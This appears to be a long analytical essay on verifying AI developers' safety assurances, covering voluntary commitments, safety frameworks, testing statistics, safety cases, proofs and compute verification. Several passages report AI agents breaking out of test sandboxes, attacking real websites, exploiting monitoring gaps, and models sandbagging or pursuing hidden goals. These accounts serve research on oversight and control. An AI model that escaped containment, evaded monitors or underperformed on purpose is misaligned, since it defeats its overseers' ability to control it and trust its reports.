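In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises by the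 end of 2024.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images.

These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as a company that did nothing. The first company might have had a good reason for silence, since details of a security system can help a thief. Earning a point was also weak evidence of good conduct, because the researchers accepted the company's own documents as evidence. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

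At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more ambitious promise, and four more joined later. They said they would set thresholds for severe risk and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Anyone could check online whether a company had published a framework. When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, found that most of the original 16 had fallen short on at least part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had still published nothing. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check because the company sets the threshold and runs the tests, and outsiders may never hear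 about a model it abandons.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 51%, so a demanding standard does not fully explain the low scores.

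The wording explains much of this. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as halting development. Even an auditor with access to every record could not establish whether a company had broken a promise to halt development "as appropriate". None of the companies scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The study didn't examine conduct, and a company might behave better or worse than its framework requires.

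### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a promise in July 2023 that looked much more precise. It set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves, and pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over four years. Jan Leike, who told Tamlyn Hunt that imperfect safety work might be good enough, co-led the team.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

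Outsiders could not have checked from published figures whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because the company disclosed neither how much computing power it had nor how much the team used. The pledge also left room for argument, because OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power in the last of the four years. Even if OpenAI had provided all of it, the team's share might have been smaller than the pledge suggested. If the company's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be about 2% of the total two years later.

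As with Biopreparat, the news came from former insiders. The pledge's effect while people believed it is harder to establish. It may have persuaded some researchers to join OpenAI or reassured people who worried about how fast the company was moving, but neither would show that the pledge led OpenAI to build more powerful models.

### Clauses about rivals

METR's original proposal for these policies allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if less careful developers were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

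Anthropic's first policy allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a comparable clause to its framework in April 2025, with conditions that included announcing the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warn that standards could weaken across the industry.

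Gan's simulations offer a serious argument for such clauses. In them, a safety rule that bound only the leading country made catastrophe more likely, because a less careful rival caught up. But to use such a clause, a developer needs to know how well its rivals protect their models, and it usually has little besides their published claims. If it wrongly decides that a rival has no safeguards and relaxes its own, the rival may see this and do the same. Two careful developers could then end up with weak safeguards that neither intended.

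### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy. Anthropic had described the old version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version has no general pledge to pause. Anthropic promises to keep the protections it already has, publishes goals it calls non-binding, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It now presents many of the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

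One reason Anthropic (2026) gives is that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

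Competition was also part of the explanation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy argues more generally that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason that matters more for the reliability of assurances. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have greatly harmed the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But the incentive resembles the one German banks faced, and outsiders have no equivalent of loan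 defaults to check Anthropic's judgements against.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that it gave the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they point out that the new risk reports depend largely on the company's own account.

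The new policy does keep some promises to delay, but they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is well ahead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
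| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

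Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. The condition in the second row is especially hard to meet because it covers every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four careful competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to prove that it is careful. The chance that all four can is only 41%, so more than half the time the promise to delay would not apply, even though every competitor was careful.

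Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if a rival lacked them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. When it can't tell what rivals are doing, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones. This is the clearest documentary evidence that a frontier developer's restraint depends on whether it can verify the restraint of others, as Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes. But the evidence is only about written policy, and Anthropic might have been no more willing to pause under the old one.

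### What happened to containment in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 tested a more basic assurance, that models under development would stay inside the environments their developers had built for them.

OpenAI assumed that the agents attacking simulated targets in its tests could not reach real ones. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through its own series of actions.) That assumption proved wrong when agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own, and said so publicly the next day. The public therefore learned this eight days after the attack ended, and 24 days after the security alert that OpenAI's staff had decided was no reason to stop.

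Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test machines were offline. It learned otherwise only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. On 30 July, a week after it began looking, it publicly reported the three break-ins it had found. The earliest had happened at least three months before.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls the ways they did so "unexpected". The Associated Press dated these incidents to the summer, so the public probably learned of them weeks later. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

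Another failure became public faster. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run, and the incident was public by 25 September. Five days is much shorter than three months, but these figures cover only failures that somebody discovered. An incident from April that is still undiscovered would make the true average delay longer.

The review also depends on the company's records being complete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If agents had used such a weakness before OpenAI fixed it, a search of the monitoring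 records might have missed what they did.

Anthropic's framework had little to do with its own incidents. The February revision removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, so they are consistent with that view, but they show that a company with one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry can still be wrong about whether a machine is connected to the internet.

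### Whether assurances changed what developers built

The release of GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a developer going ahead because it trusted its safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's case for the release rested on safeguards and restricted access. If OpenAI overestimated them, its framework allowed a release it should have blocked.

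But OpenAI also stopped work when it lost confidence in its controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, after the July break-in, the company paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI paused again in September. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

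These decisions must have been expensive, and they count against the view that safety promises are only a cover for racing. They are also hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's prediction in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He could answer, though, that the pauses were short and followed incidents rather than threshold tests.

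But the pauses are not evidence against risk compensation. If OpenAI stops when it doubts its controls and continues when it trusts them, its trust affects what it builds, and a mistake about the controls matters more. For example, before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its strengthened environments. The agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it then closed these routes. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October.

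According to the statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take some effort to exploit. OpenAI relied on this assurance to train its most advanced models for three weeks before the public saw it.

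Commercial rivalry alone might explain the pace. A developer that had no faith in its safeguards might still have released a model like Astra if it expected a competitor to do so first, and the clauses about rivals would have given it a justification. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" for its change of policy. But rivalry was presumably just as strong when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so other factors must also affect what companies release.

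To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what the same developer would have done under the same competition without the assurance. Comparing Anthropic's behavior before and after February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause, would not isolate the pledge's effect, because its models also became more capable over the same period. Comparing Anthropic with a company that kept its pledge would help, although two companies can differ for many other reasons.

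A comparison within one company, like the one economists made within German banks, would be better. If outside evaluators began checking some of a developer's models before others, researchers could compare how often the company found the checked and unchecked models to be just below a threshold, and how often it delayed their release. But frontier developers might take years to release enough models. If they delayed 10% of releases when nobody outside checked the safeguards and 30% when somebody did, researchers would need about 62 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

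A developer could provide some evidence sooner by writing down how it will respond to each possible test result before it tests a model, and giving a copy to someone outside the company. If the tests then went badly and the developer released the model anyway, the outsider would know that the release decision had not depended on the safety findings. If the developer changed its plans when a safeguard passed or failed, that would be direct evidence that the assurance affected what it built.

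## What tests, safety cases and proofs can show about an AI model

A developer that decides in advance how it will respond to a test result still needs a test that can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Tests can support the claim that a model rarely fails under certain conditions. A safety case is an argument for a larger claim, that a whole system is acceptably safe in its intended use. A mathematical proof would rule out some failures altogether. The larger claims depend on more assumptions, which someone has to check separately.

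### What a run of clean tests shows

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it could still fail 100 times a day. That rate might be acceptable for rude answers, but not for working instructions for making a nerve agent.

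A model that meets the target can easily fail this test. A model that fails on average once in 20,000 uses has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. To have a 90% chance of a clean record, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 285,000 uses. If the developer fixes a fault that the test exposed, the testers have to start again, because the earlier runs were on a different system.

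Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Flight software might have a target of less than one failure in a billion one-hour flights. Showing this by testing would require 3 billion flights without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

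The two NASA researchers also examined a popular shortcut, in which several teams separately write their own versions of the same program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 flights, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion flights. But confirming that they fail independently would take the enormous number of tests that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

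OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, others should prevent or limit the harm. Three filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would together miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent. But if one harmful request in 1,000 is written in a code that none of the filters can read, together they will miss at least one in 1,000. Extra layers still help, but multiplying their failure rates can make them look far safer than they are.

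*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) distinguishes meeting a dependability target from demonstrating that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the 1993 paper. A system might meet such a requirement without anyone being able to show it beforehand. Developers do not usually supply a rigorous demonstration for the most critical software, but this does not mean that the software is unreliable.

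### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this assumption can fail. In a *distribution shift*, the conditions of use differ from those of the test, for example because users try harder than the testers did to defeat the safeguards. A *black swan* is an input that makes the model fail catastrophically but is so rare that testers never come across it.

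For example, suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary requests. Users send it a million requests a day, and 1% of these come from people trying to break its safeguards, who succeed once in 100 attempts. The model then fails about 101 times a day. Testers who send it 30,000 ordinary requests have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. They would then report a failure rate below one in 10,000. The actual rate would be slightly above that limit overall, and 100 times the limit for the people trying to break the safeguards, who are the most likely to do harm.

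Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently during them.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects results to vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

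Evaluators also need more time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed to five business days of testing GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A computer can send thousands of requests in four days, but experts need longer to devise new attacks and interpret the answers.

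Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they don't do it to serve a long-term goal beyond the task. That finding is useful even though nobody can attach a one-in-a-million failure rate to it.

### Looking inside the model

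Testers who can only send a model requests and read its answers have *black-box* access. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. With *white-box* access, testers can read a model's weights and follow the calculations inside it. They can compute which small change to a request would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, while black-box testers have to guess. They can also *fine-tune* a copy (train it further on a particular task) to find out whether it has an ability that it refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results.

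A 2025 Anthropic experiment gives some support to this argument. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of giving whatever answers the scoring system used in its training preferred, even where that system was flawed. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. Four teams is a very small sample, though, and the training data may have helped more than the weights because it described the scoring system's flaws.

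In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the nonprofit FAR.AI reported on an exercise with five models. One team had trained some of the models to perform badly on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify them, even by examining the models' internals. Fine-tuning with a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

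OpenAI gave some of this access to outside assessors in November 2026. METR can study the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, METR can question copies of the model saved at different points in training and read records of what it did. This could reveal when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. ITPro reports that Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

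A search with this kind of access should find more failures than random testing, but it is harder to interpret when it finds none. If testers draw requests at random from real use and see no failures, they can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate. That rule doesn't apply to a targeted search, so testers who find nothing that way have to judge how likely a better search would be to find a failure.

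### Four kinds of safety argument

A safety case brings test results together with other evidence and makes those judgements explicit. Under the method Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer first describes the whole system and the setting in which it will run. The developer then lists the specific outcomes it has to rule out, such as a thief copying the weights, and argues that no part of the system will cause any of them, either alone or by interacting with other parts.

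The arguments fall into four types:

- *Inability*: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without any restrictions.
- *Control*: the model might be able to cause one if it had free rein, but the safeguards prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

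Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise suggests starting with tests for dangerous abilities and turning to safeguards or the model's own behaviour later. Developers have already begun this shift. Anthropic gave up the inability argument for biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI's classification of Astra makes an inability argument for hacking hard to make.

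The later types are harder to support. Deference, for instance, first requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got top marks on all three.

A miniature inability case shows where the weak points are:

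| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot take over a well-defended company network, even if a user removes its safeguards |
| Argument | To do this it would have to gain an administrator's account, and a model that cannot do so in a practice network cannot do so in a real one |
| Evidence | After fine-tuning on examples from human experts, the model failed in all 300 attempts on the practice network |
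| Assumptions | The fine-tuning brought out the model's full ability, the practice network is no harder than real ones, and new tools will not make the model much better at this |

By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts with no successes show only, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. If its true success rate is 0.5%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests are therefore evidence that the model rarely succeeds, but they don't support the claim that it cannot. The developer could limit the number of attempts, but the safety case would then depend on a safeguard and would no longer be an inability argument.

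The assumptions may be harder to defend than the numbers. The case also assumes that test designers can think of attack strategies about as well as real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers are unlikely to find the best way of combining a model with other software, so a new tool can undermine the case after the model's release.

### Safety cases in practice

In January 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research sketched a control case for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak sensitive data. They assume the worst about the model. A red team builds versions that try to leak data, and the developer measures how often its safeguards stop them.

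The case holds only if the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 through a software flaw that nobody at the company knew about. Unless a red team had found that flaw before the models did, the case would have wrongly seemed sound.

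Later in 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside organisation, reviewed the report and broadly agreed. The report is closer to a real safety case than the British sketch, because it concerns actual models and METR challenged its reasoning.

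OpenAI set out its plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 while training of its most capable models was on hold. The paper proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

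The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines, some of which would make later checks easier. Developers would keep agents' records in storage that nobody can edit, and use a monitoring system that automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. The automated graders that reward a model would not have access to its written reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that earned higher rewards, and people who read it later would learn less about what the model was doing.

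The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", so a case for training in a sealed environment would not show that the same model is safe on a customer's computer.

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It said these requirements slowed its releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders can check the conclusions only if OpenAI lets someone independent examine the argument and evidence.

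A gap can also go unnoticed in a long safety case, as happened with the Nimrod's. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a safety case alongside a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking whether the safety case still holds and to withdraw approval if it does not.

### Whether companies will produce strong cases

A safety case for an AI system that could outperform human experts at almost everything would have to cover much more than the examples so far. It would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model, a level of security that RAND considered impossible at present. It would also have to address the risk of company insiders using the model to seize power, and rule out *scheming*, in which a model behaves well until it has a good opportunity to pursue other aims.

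Evidence against scheming is hard to collect because a scheming model would also pass many tests. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming and would accept a 1% chance. The reviewer needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If every honest model and half of all scheming models pass a test, a pass is only twice as likely from an honest model. Five such tests would be enough if they were independent, but they may not be, since a scheming model that can pass one may be able to pass the others.

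People who start with different beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same case. If a second reviewer initially put the risk at 50%, the evidence that brought the first reviewer down to 1% would bring the second down to about 4%. Both calculations are correct, and a government that had to choose between them would have no agreed starting estimate.

Control might help more, since it does not require the model to be honest. But safeguards that could contain a very capable model might be so restrictive that its developer fell behind rivals. Developers could use earlier AI systems to speed up safety research, but they would first have to establish that those systems were not sabotaging it.

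A company that could not complete a safety case might have to stop for years. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will stop for days or weeks, but if it stopped for several years, it could cease to be a frontier developer. Managers who fear leaving the lead to less careful rivals would probably continue with a weaker case, unless governments or an agreement between companies made everyone wait.

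Safety cases can still help a company see which safeguards are weakest, and publishing them gives critics specific claims to challenge. But a test contributes little if a good result would go into the safety case and a bad one would not change anyone's decision. If a company is likely to go ahead anyway, tests that could produce clear evidence of danger may be more useful.

### What a proof would need

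A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system is safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the name *Guaranteed Safe AI* to approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
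- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, an AI system might control the valve that fills a water tank, with the specification that the tank never holds more than 1,000 litres. According to the world model, water enters at no more than 10 litres a minute and the valve takes no more than five minutes to close. Engineers add a small program that starts closing the valve at 900 litres, whatever the AI system commands. They can then prove, without understanding the AI system, that the tank will never hold more than 950 litres if the world model is correct.

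Suppose someone then replaces the pump with one that delivers 30 litres a minute. The valve still starts to close at 900 litres, but another 150 can flow in before it shuts, which is enough to overflow the 1,000-litre tank. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the world model it relied on is now wrong, and no proof could have established that the model would stay right.

Parnas knew only of proofs about short programs, but researchers have since proved useful things about much longer ones. In 2009, an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took years. AI systems that write proofs could reduce this work considerably, because a small program can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author.

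Proofs about neural networks have covered much smaller systems than those now in use. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. In 2024, a group led by Jason Gross proved that small networks built like language models reached at least a certain accuracy when picking the largest number from a list. Frontier models have billions of weights or more. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of a harmful answer that covers everything people ask them.

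Proofs are more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself. Amazon's cloud business has used automated reasoning to check whether a network's settings leave a path to the internet. This method could have found the connection Anthropic had left open, but probably not the flaw in a service that OpenAI's models were allowed to use.

Supporters can answer that a world model need not be perfect. It can include probabilities and allow a wide margin, as the engineers could have done by assuming a much stronger pump. A world model also lets critics see the assumptions, which is a real advantage over a developer's general statement that a system is safe. But someone still has to test those assumptions against the world. If the model includes the claim that a rare event happens less than once in a million uses, the rule of three also applies to that claim.

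This is manageable for a water tank, and perhaps for a power grid, where engineers know the physics well. It is much harder for a system that talks to millions of people, because its effects depend on what those people believe and do next. It is easier to prove that a model meets a narrower specification, such as being unable to send data outside a building, but that rules out fewer kinds of harm.

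### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that proving an AI system safe is impossible in principle. Their best-known mathematical support is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Rice showed that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

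No checker can always tell whether a program would ever send a forbidden message. Suppose one could. Take any program, remove its ability to send messages, and add an instruction to send the forbidden message as soon as it finishes. The new program sends the message exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program eventually finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

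In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no program could reliably contain a superintelligent AI, because it would have to decide whether any given program would harm people. Results like these lend some support to the impossibility claims that Hunt took from Yampolskiy, but they apply to procedures that must work for every program. A regulator needs evidence only about the particular system that a developer wants to use.

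People can prove properties of particular programs, as the seL4 team did. A checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, but if its assumptions hold, it will never approve an unsafe one. Developers who want approval would then have to build systems whose safety is easy to prove. In 2025, Gabriel Melo and colleagues similarly proposed that developers build AI from parts with proven properties and ensure that it always stops.

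Rice's theorem does not directly apply to a model that can read and write only a limited amount of text. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But if it recognises 100,000 different words or word fragments, there are 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 of them, far too many to test in practice. The practical obstacles are the size of the models and the difficulty of describing harm, and neither follows from the theorem. Better methods might reduce both obstacles, though not necessarily before developers build much more powerful systems.

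An outsider has to take different things on trust with each method:

| Method | Claim it can support | Who can repeat the check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | After n clean runs, the model probably fails in fewer than about 3 in n uses of the same kind | Anyone who can query the same version of the model often enough | Real use may differ from the tests |
| Search with access to internals | A skilled team found no hidden goal or ability | The few outsiders whom the developer admits | A better search might have found one |
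| Safety case | The system is acceptably safe in a stated use, if the assumptions hold | Anyone can check the reasoning of a published case, but only people with access can check the evidence | Dangers that the authors did not think of |
| Proof | The system always meets its specification within the world model | Anyone with the code, the proof and a proof checker | The world model or the specification may be wrong |

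## Checking computing power and which model is running

Some claims about AI development can be checked without judging whether a model is safe. They include how many chips a developer has, how much training it did on them, which model is answering customers, and whether the developer really ran a stated test on that model. These questions have correct answers, but the evidence includes model weights and training methods that a developer has good reason to keep secret. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the answers without seeing the weights or methods.

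### Training records

Training changes a model's weights slightly at each of many steps, using a new batch of data each time. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep records of this process for inspectors to check. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and computes a *hash* of each copy. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash.
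2. The developer gives the hashes to the inspector, who cannot work out the weights from them but can tell later if someone has altered a copy.
3. After training, the inspector picks intervals between saved copies at random. The developer supplies the weights, data and code for those intervals on a computer that both sides have secured.
4. The inspector repeats the training for each interval and compares the result with the next saved copy.

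If 1% of the intervals are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If the record has 30,000 intervals, the inspector would repeat only 1% of the training to check that sample.

The method is much weaker if few intervals are false. A developer could join the records of two real training runs so that only the interval at the join is false, and checking 300 of 30,000 intervals would have a 1% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests also running a test that takes little computation on every interval, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights.

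A training record can also be false even if rerunning every interval gives the recorded result. For example, the "training" code might copy in weights that the developer prepared earlier and hid in the data. Possible defences include making the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, and checking that each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains, which is a serious gap because frontier developers rely on reinforcement learning.

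### Accounting for the remaining chip time

An accurate record of one training run doesn't rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. *Compute accounting* is meant to rule this out by comparing the work a developer declares with the work its chips could have done.

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. The inspector calculates that the declared training would take 20 million chip-hours if the chips ran at 50% of their theoretical speed. The chips may have run at only 42%, which would account for the other 4 million chip-hours, or 2,000 of them may have been used for a secret project for almost three months.

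Power meters could help distinguish between these explanations, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But a chip's power use also depends on its temperature, its cooling and the type of calculation. Baker and colleagues consider the method unfinished and suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

### Attestation by the chip

A customer or regulator could use an attestation from secure hardware to check whether the model in use is the one that auditors tested. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software. That software computes a hash of the model and signs the attestation, a statement containing the hash, with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the tested model. This would expose some forms of configuration drift if the attestation also covered the filters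 and tools around the model.

Some of the technology for these checks already exists. NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and other companies have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their secret data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

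Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

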